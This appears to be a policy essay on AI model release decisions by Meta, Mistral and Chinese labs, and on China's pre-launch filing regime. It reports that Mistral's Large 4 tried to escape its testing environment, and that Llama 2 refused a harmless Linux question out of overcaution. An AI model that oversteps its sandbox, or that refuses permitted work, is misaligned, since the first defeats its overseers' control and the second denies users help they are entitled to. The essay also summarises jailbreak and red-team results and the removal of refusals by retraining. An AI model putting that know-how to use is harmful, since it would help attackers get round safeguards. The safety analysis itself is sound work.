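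Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its AI app and on its website. It was Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Only selected partners got API access, and Fortune (2026) noted that this made the model even more closed than those of Meta's rivals, which anyone could pay to use. Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, Ars Technica reported in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

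Meta published its safety evidence twenty days later, in far more detail than it had for Llama 4. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that without safeguards the model would probably count as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Less than two years earlier, Meta had judged the same risk from Llama 3.1 to be low. Meta said its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", the level its rules required for release.

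Meta described three kinds of safeguard for these risks: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting and deterring persistent misuse, and watching for suspicious patterns over a longer period. The deployed system refused 98.0% of the requests in one biological test set and 99.4% in a chemical one. If Meta had published the weights, users could have run the model outside Meta's monitoring and trained away the refusals.

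The report also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the hardest steps of making and using such weapons.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

A higher score means a more capable and potentially more dangerous model. By these figures, publishing Muse Spark would have added some risk in chemistry and little or none in the other two areas. There was a fair case for publishing it on marginal risk alone. Meta instead based its decision on the absolute level of danger, which avoids measuring risk against a baseline that rises with every release.

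### The partial return to open weights

Meta started publishing weights again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. It has 30 billion parameters, and its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard one that allows almost any use, according to TechCentral.ie. In an essay released that day, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI, ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He also promised to release the weights of a much stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

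Meta took more than nine weeks to release those weights. In the meantime, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months for safety tests and security reviews (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He used the delay to argue that companies already have enough reason to be careful, because users avoid AI they can't trust and courts can punish harm.

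On 12 October Meta launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) described as the company's most capable to date. On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. The prices of the Wonder models below come from Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*, and the conditions on Muse Spark Open come from Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

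| Model | Released in 2026 | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Users of Meta's AI app and website, selected API partners | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Anyone who downloads it | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | API customers and users of Muse Code, Meta's coding tool | $4 per million tokens sent, $20 per million received |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Muse Code subscribers | Reportedly from $50 a month |
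| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Anyone who downloads it | Free, but larger companies need a separate licence to sell access |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. The licence requires a company with more than $20 million in revenue over the past twelve months to sign a separate agreement before offering the model to customers through an API. This limit affects many ordinary hosting companies, whereas Llama's had affected only a few very large ones. Developers may still use the model to train smaller ones, in keeping with Zuckerberg's August essay, which defended learning from another model's output.

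This release was in one respect more careful than Meta's Llama releases. The public had been using closed versions of Muse Spark for six months, so Meta had a chance to observe misuse before it published weights it couldn't recall. In its announcement, Meta said that it had given the open version extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release, but it didn't mention any lessons from those six months. The model card contained detailed results, but Meta promised the full evaluation report only "soon". The delay mattered more than it would have for a closed model, because anyone who found a serious problem in the report would find it after the weights had spread.

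### Wang's reasons for keeping the strongest model closed

Wang has given two reasons. According to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), he said at a conference in June 2026 that Meta has many ways to reduce risks when it puts a model in a product, and that this is "much harder to do" with an open model. In October, according to TechCentral.ie's summary of a Bloomberg report, he said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

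The safety reason is technically correct, and it applies to Muse Wonder. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would be high-risk for chemical and biological misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). But we can't tell from Wonder whether safety or money mattered more, because both are reasons to keep it closed. The models that Meta opened are better evidence on that question.

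If safety had decided the matter, Meta would have kept Muse Spark closed for as long as it seemed dangerous without safeguards. Its April finding about the model got worse in July, when Meta (2026) reported that it could not rule out high risk from version 1.1 in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. Three months later, Meta published the weights of version 1.2. Unless the newer version was less capable in these areas, which would be surprising, Meta was relying on the extra safety training. Others had undone such training in Llama 2 for under $200. A much larger model costs more to retrain, but Meta also helped people retrain it. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for retraining the model, which legitimate developers want and attackers can also use.

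Meta could defend the decision by saying that the marginal risk had fallen because other developers had published stronger models since April, though it didn't make this argument in its announcement. There is some evidence for the argument, since three Chinese open models scored higher than Muse Spark Open on a test of coding agents, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. But a coding test doesn't measure ability in biology.

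Commercial reasons explain the timing better. Meta opened Muse Spark three days after it had a better model to sell. It priced Muse Wonder the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the $20 million limit on Muse Spark Open stops larger hosting companies from undercutting Meta with its own model unless they reach an agreement first. Krikorian reports that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money. Meta had a strong reason to want more of that money, since it expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that openness cost Meta little had depended on Meta not selling access to its models, which it was doing by 2026.

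Money explains less of Meta's decision in April. Muse Spark was behind its leading rivals, as Wang admitted, and Meta barely sold access to it, so there was little revenue to protect. Meta was also about to release a model in which it had just found a level of biological risk that it had never reported for Llama. Safety concerns probably contributed to the decision, alongside a wish to stop handing technology to competitors after Llama 4. By October, commercial motives explain more of what Meta did, and Wang's mention of performance suggests that he wasn't claiming to act on safety alone.

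When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it had not said whether it would ever publish the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If Meta publishes them as soon as a stronger model goes on sale, without better protection against retraining or evidence that the added risk is small, it will be hard to believe that safety was the main reason for keeping Wonder closed.

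## Mistral's releases by torrent link, September 2023 to 2026

LLaMA's weights spread by BitTorrent against Meta's wishes. Less than seven months later Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded by former Google and Meta researchers, chose to release its first model the same way. It posted a torrent link to Mistral 7B on Twitter in late September 2023, and by the following April it had released two stronger models by torrent. Mistral took more care over its largest model, Large 4, in October 2026, offering it through an API for three weeks before publishing the weights.

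### How a torrent release works

To release a model by torrent, a developer runs a program that cuts the files into small pieces and calculates a fingerprint, called a hash, for each piece. The developer then posts a magnet link, a short string of text containing a hash that identifies the whole package. Anyone who pastes the link into a torrent program can find people who have the files, download pieces from several of them at once and check each piece against its hash. People who keep sharing a complete copy are called seeders.

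404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* explained that the files stay available as long as one seeder remains online, even if the developer stops sharing them. The developer also can't replace them with a corrected version under the same link, because changed files would have a different hash and need a new link.

Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but on a site such as Hugging Face they can warn users on the model's page and stop new downloads. Mistral also put its first model on Hugging Face, so the main effect of the torrent was that Mistral could not stop new downloads.

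### Three releases in seven months

Mistral AI's announcement *Mistral 7B*, dated 27 September 2023, offered the model under the Apache 2.0 licence for use "without restrictions". The model had 7.3 billion parameters and, in the company's own tests, beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size on every benchmark. Mistral also released Mistral 7B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. A paper followed in October.

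Mixtral 8x7B came out in December with even less explanation. VentureBeat's *Mistral shocks AI community as latest open source model eclipses GPT-3.5 performance* described a torrent link with no blog post or demonstration. Mistral published a blog post a few days later, on 11 December, and a paper in January. By Mistral's figures, Mixtral equalled or beat GPT-3.5, so about a year after ChatGPT's launch, anyone with the right hardware could download and run a model of similar ability. Mistral posted a link to the larger Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024 and published the details about a week later, on 17 April according to Mistral AI's *Changelog*.

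OpenAI described GPT-2 and its risks months before releasing the full weights. Mistral released the weights of both Mixtral models first and described the models afterwards, so outsiders had no chance to assess them before they spread.

In its founding statement, Mistral AI promised to release models "progressively and methodically". Its stated aim was to close the performance gap between open and closed models, though the wording resembles iterative deployment. Mistral did make a safety argument, quoted by 404 Media, that public institutions and companies could audit open models for flaws and detect misuse. It was relying on others to monitor its models, whereas OpenAI expected to learn from its own releases by watching how people used them.

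### The safety material for Mistral 7B

Mistral said in its announcement that Mistral 7B Instruct "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that the company looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. 404 Media checked archived copies of the page and reported that Mistral added this statement only after a safety researcher had publicised the model's answers. The notice for the base model, reproduced in Microsoft's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-v01*, says that the model has no moderation mechanism because it is a pretrained base model. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained further in how to respond to people.

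In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) offered two optional safeguards. One was a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, which told the model to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. Anyone running the weights could leave it out. With the prompt, the Instruct model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test. They gave no refusal rate without it, so the result does not show how much the prompt helped.

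The prompt made the model slightly less useful. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, the model got 6.84 with no system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with Meta's prompt for Llama 2. Jiang and colleagues also asked both companies' chat models how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. With its safety prompt, Llama 2 refused on the ground that harming processes was unethical, while Mistral's model explained the command.

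The other safeguard was to have the model classify text as acceptable or as containing illegal activity, hateful or violent content, or unqualified advice. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a balanced set of ordinary and adversarial prompts. They reported that 99.4% of the prompts the model classified as acceptable were in fact acceptable (precision), and that it classified 95.6% of the acceptable prompts correctly (recall).

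If the test had 1,000 acceptable prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, the model would pass 956 of the acceptable prompts and wrongly block 44. It would also let through about six harmful prompts, since 99.4% of everything it passed was acceptable (956 ÷ 962 ≈ 0.994). That is a good result for a small model checking its own input, though people trying to evade the filter might find prompts unlike those in the test.

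Mistral published nothing comparable to the red-teaming results that Meta had released with Llama 2 ten weeks earlier.

### Tests by outsiders

The researcher Paul Röttger publicised Mistral 7B's answers, compiling a list of 178 prompts and replies. He and 404 Media found that the model would explain how to kill one's wife, describe benefits of ethnic cleansing and give instructions for making crack cocaine. It refused to say how to beat one's wife but gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street.

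These tests showed that the model would produce dreadful answers, but they didn't show that it gave criminals much information they couldn't already get. 404 Media acknowledged that such information was already online, but noted that Google first shows a domestic violence hotline to someone who asks how to kill his wife. Röttger's complaint was narrower and harder to rebut. He said that Mistral had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them, and that if it meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have told people.

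Later tests found that Mistral's models still had weak safeguards. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco researchers ran automated attacks on eight open models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, and most often against Mistral Large 2. The security scorecard *Mistral Large*, from 0DIN, rates the same model "High Risk" and counts 391 vulnerabilities, although the count depends partly on how hard people have looked.

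*Hannibal Mistral*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, tested Ministral 8B, a small model from December 2025, with plain requests instead of attacks. Its author drew 30 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that a model should refuse. The author scored the replies with the benchmark's automatic grader and checked some of the most harmful ones by hand. Ministral refused 77% of the prompts. With only 30 prompts, the rate on the full set could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%. The author called the result "not great", but found that Mistral's recent releases were safer than earlier ones.

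### Mistral's reply

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, answered the criticism within days. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he described models as a tool, "almost as a programming language", which people can use to write malware or ordinary software. On this view, whoever builds an application is responsible for making it safe. In November he applied the argument to the European Union's planned AI law. Willison (2023) quoted him as saying that governments ban malware rather than regulate C, a programming language that can be used to write it.

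The argument works well for companies that sell products. A bank with a chatbot has a reputation to protect and can add its own filters. There is some evidence that filters help. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* rates the model "Very Good" overall on a French safety benchmark when a filter checks its output. According to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast interview, Mensch also expected application makers to demand safer models if regulators held them responsible, creating "second order pressure" on model developers.

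But Mensch's division of responsibility leaves nobody in charge when someone runs Mistral 7B at home to plan a crime. That person is both the application's developer and its only user, so he has no reason to install a filter, and no regulator knows that his application exists.

The comparison with C is also limited because a language model can supply the knowledge of how malware should work, which a programmer writing it in C must already have. How much this matters depends on how capable the model is. In 2023, Mistral 7B probably added little to a web search. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that in 2026 Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. He claimed that Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He had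 a reason to exaggerate, since he was arguing against French dependence on an American company, but if he was right, the comparison with C had become much less apt for Mistral's models.

Mistral's position also depends on builders knowing what they are building on, but the company has told them little. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, which the company treats as proprietary. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no paper or datasheet for Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. Mistral also trained Mistral 7B Instruct to do what users asked but left others to decide what it should refuse, so the model was never a neutral base.

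Mistral has since given builders more help, launching a moderation service in November 2024 and Shieldstral, a small safety classifier with open weights, in August 2026. Both are consistent with Mensch's view because builders can choose whether to use them.

### Closed and open flagships

Mistral stopped publishing the weights of its best model in December 2023, less than three months after its first release. It offered Mistral Medium, then its strongest model, only through an API, and in February 2024 it did the same with a new flagship, Mistral Large. TIME reported that Mistral also struck a deal that month to offer its models to Microsoft's customers in exchange for computing power. Two months later, Mistral gave away another strong model, Mixtral 8x22B, while still charging for its flagship.

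Mensch told the French Tech Journal that Mistral gave its technology away in its first year so that developers would adopt it, run it where they liked and modify it. A company can use free models to attract customers and then sell them a better one.

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | December 2023 | Not published |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Not published |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Published under a proprietary licence |
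| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Not published |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Published under Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Published under a modified MIT licence |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Published 23 days after the API preview |

Mistral had closed and reopened its flagship without claiming that one model was more dangerous than another. Customers' wish for control is a better explanation, and that wish grew stronger in June 2026, when the United States temporarily restricted access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that holds the weights does not have to worry about losing access this way.

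### Large 4

Mistral made Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, available through its API on 6 October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 50 billion at a time. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that Mistral would release the weights later that month, after security tests. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reported that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would test a version with fewer restrictions before the release, which was then planned for 27 October.

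Testing a less restricted version makes sense for an open model, because users can remove the restrictions themselves. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it.

news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October. The licence allows commercial use and retraining, but companies need a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model as a service. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, Mistral trained the published model for three weeks longer than the version API customers had been using, and said the extra training improved its coding and cyber defence. Its score on an index of cybersecurity ability rose only from 50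 to 51. Still, some of what Mistral learned from the preview may not apply to the published weights, which it can't recall.

The release was most likely to add risk in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4* listed at least five Chinese open models that scored higher on general ability, but the Large 4 preview scored 82% on one test of cybersecurity tasks, ahead of 79% for the best Chinese model listed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1%, and both declined some tasks. Mistral presented Large 4's compliance with such requests as an advantage, since defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Attackers do the same work, and the model can distinguish them from defenders only by what they type.

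Mistral's main safety figure was Large 4's 96.6% refusal rate for malicious requests, the highest it had measured for any open model. news.at described these as requests for help with cyberattacks, while iXBT described the figure as an average over three benchmarks, including StrongREJECT. Either way, Large 4 did not refuse about one request in 29. If each rewording of a refused request independently had the same chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50). Mistral could detect such attempts over its API but not on a privately owned server. The server's owner could also retrain the model to stop refusing, as others had done with Llama 2.

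Mistral acknowledged that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and said that it had adapted its safeguards. It also warned that the protections on its API would not automatically carry over to copies customers ran themselves. This warning was much franker than the one it had added to Mistral 7B's page. But news.at noted that all the test results came from Mistral, and that Mistral had not said in its documents whether Large 4 counted as a model with systemic risk under European law, which would bring stricter duties. Neither news.at nor iXBT reported any findings from the experts and authorities who had been promised the less restricted version, so the public could not judge whether their tests supported the release.

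## China's filing requirement before public launch

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must in practice satisfy the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it launches. This procedure, known as filing (*bei'an*), is based on rules called the Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023. Officials test the model by asking it questions, mainly to find out whether it produces content that the government prohibits.

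### What the Interim Measures require

The CAC and six other agencies issued the rules in July 2023. According to AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. Under these rules, a developer can train a model and use it internally without filing, however powerful the model is.

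Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but it roughly means services that could influence what people believe or get them to act together. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found that regulators generally apply the requirement to every chatbot and image generator open to the public, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

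The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter than the final measures. The Library of Congress's *China* (2023) lists several of the changes, and Sun and Zeng describe others in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
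| Training data | Ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve it |
| Illegal output | Prevent the model from producing it again within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it |
| Users' real identities | Providers must ask for them | Requirement deleted |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None in the Measures themselves |

Sun and Zeng think several of the changes came from comments by legal experts and by companies including Baidu and Xiaomi. Some of the old requirements were close to impossible to meet, such as guaranteeing the accuracy of training data that comes largely from the internet. Removing the fines was a limited concession, because under Article 21 regulators still apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order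 corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The final text also dropped the explicit requirement to complete the assessment before launch. Article 17 bases its filing requirement on rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Those rules cover services such as news feeds, short videos and search rankings (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). Under them, a company must file within ten working days of starting a service. Read literally, the Interim Measures would therefore let a company launch its chatbot before filing, but regulators have not applied them that way.

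### The procedure

Since 2023 the CAC has run two filings side by side. The older algorithm filing is largely a formality. The newer one, which Chinese lawyers call large model filing, involves direct tests of the model. Bit Wise's interviews suggest that in 2024 a company with a public chatbot went through roughly these steps:

1. It completed the older algorithm filing.
2. It submitted a security self-assessment, its agreement with users, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
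3. It gave the provincial office of the CAC test accounts for the unreleased model.
4. Testers questioned the model. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the company retrained it and the testers tried again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The CAC accepted the filing once it was satisfied with the model's behaviour.
6. The provincial office announced the filing, and the central CAC later added it to a national list.

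Some of the lawyers said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Some had heard the CAC paid outside agencies to do the testing. It was also unclear whether companies applied on their own initiative or waited for the CAC to ask. Practice may have differed between provinces, and the lawyers said it kept changing. Officials appeared to stay in touch with companies after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

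An app that directly uses a model already on the list needs only a simpler procedure, called registration, which a local office of the CAC handles. For example, a travel company that builds a booking assistant on a filed chatbot could register the assistant without going through the full model tests. Officials then don't have to test the same model again for every app, but they may miss problems that the travel company adds, since new instructions can change how a chatbot behaves. Both filed and registered apps must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

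### Ernie Bot

Baidu, a Chinese search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and to the general public on 31 August, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. Google opened Bard in similar stages that spring but removed its waiting list after about seven weeks, whereas Ernie Bot's invitation-only stage lasted more than five months.

The Interim Measures can't explain why Baidu began with invitations, because the CAC had not yet published even a draft. Baidu may have had the same worries as Google about computing power and embarrassing answers. The rules explain much better when the invited phase ended. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" by 4 September, less than three weeks after the rules took effect. Eleven developers are unlikely to have finished their own testing at the same time by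 coincidence. Sun and Zeng caution that the rules may not have required all eleven to file, and that some may have filed to avoid trouble later.

Baidu's five months with invited users gave it a chance to find faults before the public did, a benefit OpenAI also hopes to get from early release. OpenAI chose when to open ChatGPT to everyone, whereas Baidu could add invited users as it wished but apparently needed official acceptance before opening its service to the public.

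Bit Wise suggests that some developers waiting for acceptance might focus on business customers, where they face fewer regulatory hurdles, or launch abroad first. The filing requirement may therefore change who gets a model early without slowing its development.

### Question banks and pass rates

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) gave companies the standard they needed to test against for the assessment in Article 17, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the document, which is known as TC260-003. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reported that the committee's October 2023 draft listed 31 risks in five categories and barred developers from using any data source with more than 5% illegal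 or inappropriate content.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, turned TC260-003 into a national standard on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks and keeps the 5% limit on data sources. Eight risks are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism and harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

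The developer has to write three banks of test questions, update them at least monthly and test its model on a random sample from each. The numbers of questions below are minimums.

| What the test checks | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
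| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Without the last test, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost every question. The questions that a general chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health. The chatbot therefore has to answer some questions about Chinese politics, and in ways that officials will accept.

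Suppose a company tests a cautious chatbot. In both the human and the software checks, 940 of 1,000 answers (94%) are free of the listed risks, so it passes the first test. It passes the second by refusing 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97%). But it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer (8%), which is over the limit of 15 (5%). The standard requires a chatbot to pass every test, so this one fails the output assessment as a whole.

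The company could make the chatbot less cautious until it refused only 12 of those ordinary questions, but it might then answer more of the forbidden ones too. If it refused only 280 of the 300 questions it should refuse, it would fail the second test, which requires 285. To pass both tests, the company would need to teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart, which is harder than making it more or less cautious overall.

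A developer that writes its own questions can also make them easy. The standard limits this by requiring at least 50 questions in the main bank for each risk in the first two categories and at least 20 for each other risk. Those minimums account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, though, and a question about a risk can still be easy. The officials' own tests are a better check, but outsiders don't know which questions they include.

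Several companies subject to the tests, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to draft the 2025 standard. They could tell the committee what was technically feasible, but they had an interest in thresholds they could meet. CSET, the American research centre that published the English translation, says it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

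### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

The list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. Some dangerous answers would fall under broader entries, such as promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health or producing content that other laws prohibit, so a developer's question bank could include a question about making a nerve agent. But a refusal doesn't show what the model knows, or how much it would help someone who got around the refusal. Meta tried to measure such help in its two uplift studies for Llama 3.1, but the Chinese standard doesn't require similar studies.

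A 90% pass rate also makes more sense for common, moderate harms than for rare, extreme ones. If a chatbot gives 100 biased or misleading answers in 1,000, each usually does limited harm, and the company can correct the model later. But a single workable recipe for a pandemic virus would be intolerable, even if the other 999 answers were perfect.

The standard does deal with some threats to the model itself. Developers must audit their code, monitor for malicious inputs from users and look for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. These checks mostly protect the service from attackers, and only indirectly reduce the harm it could do to other people.

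The exemption for internal use leaves another gap, because an AI system that its developers could not control might cause damage inside the company before it was offered to the public and Article 17 applied. Even for public services, a developer sends documents and test accounts only when the model is nearly ready to launch.

Still, Chinese officials already have access to chatbots before their public launch and can delay them. Adding a test for biological or cyber misuse to this review would be much easier than creating a review from nothing. Bit Wise notes that a licensing system could become a powerful way to govern future frontier risks. Officials would need different expertise to use it that way, since someone who can recognise prohibited political content may be unable to judge a laboratory protocol.

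### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps or functions had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The August totals below come from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The end-of-2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Subtracting the 2025 additions from them gives the end-of-2024 totals.

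| Date | Services filed | Apps or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures show that the procedure hasn't stopped developers from launching many products, though ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that they are not a count of Chinese models or companies. The CAC accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026.

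The notice for September and October lists 133 new filings but only one change to an existing filing. Chinese developers update their models often, so most updates probably go out under the service's existing filing. Under the 2025 standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but the standard doesn't require officials to test the model again. If so, the main obstacle would be the first launch. A company with a filed chatbot could then improve it in small steps with little delay, which would favour the frequent releases that OpenAI recommends. But the notice doesn't explain what counts as a change, so the single entry is weak evidence for this.

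### Registration or licensing

Scholars disagree about whether filing is registration, in which a company tells the government what it is offering, or in effect a licence, which requires the government's permission. Bit Wise quotes two specialists in Chinese AI policy who came to nearly opposite conclusions.

Angela Huyue Zhang wrote, citing lawyers, that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices of the CAC and did not need a licence before launch. The wording of the Measures supports her. Article 17 requires a filing, while Article 23 separately requires companies to obtain a permit wherever another law calls for one. The omission of a permit requirement from Article 17 was therefore evidently deliberate.

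Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Bit Wise's account of the tests supports him. If officials can examine a chatbot before launch and keep it offline until the company changes it, the company needs their permission to launch.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so the lack of recorded rejections is inconclusive. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. This may be worse for the company than a formal refusal, since it could spend months revising a model without ever receiving a decision it could challenge.

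The Chinese technology news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the procedure. Some of the rest were presumably held up in it, but Bit Wise notes that academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Even if none of those 60 had filed, more than 100 other models had not completed the procedure. Nobody outside the government knows how many of their developers had applied.

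Apple's experience also suggests that filing is more than a formality. The company completed a filing for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones, on 8 July 2026. In *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了*, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 called the filing possibly the most important regulatory hurdle before the features could launch in mainland China. It also cited a Reuters report that Apple would use models from Baidu and Alibaba to comply with Chinese rules.

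Sheehan's description is more accurate for a new public chatbot, while Zhang's fits an app built on a model that officials have already accepted. Much of the disagreement may come from treating the two procedures as one. However, the evidence on how officials handle the full filing dates mostly from 2024, and they may have relaxed it since. In August of that year the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify the filing of large models and reduce its cost to companies. A lawyer had told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of applications and might reserve the full procedure for high-risk models. New filings still outnumbered new registrations in 2025, by 446 to 330, but in September and October 2026 registrations made up nearly two-thirds of new entries (224 of 357).

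## Chinese labs' open-weight releases, 2024 to 2026

Chinese developers must satisfy a regulator before opening a chatbot to the public in China, but several publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. By July 2026 they supplied practically all the up-to-date open language models, according to the Transpacifica newsletter article *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* The best-known developers and their models are DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba (Qwen); Moonshot AI (Kimi); Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai (GLM); and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo).

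### Pace, licences and previews

The table draws on a release list from DeepSeek (2026), The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and the models' licences.

| Developer | Pace | Licence | What came before the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 13 model releases from V3 (26 December 2024) to October 2026 | MIT since R1 | A trial version of R1 on its website; nothing for the V4 preview |
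| Alibaba | Many sizes in each generation | Apache 2.0 for most open Qwen3 models | Some top models never got open weights |
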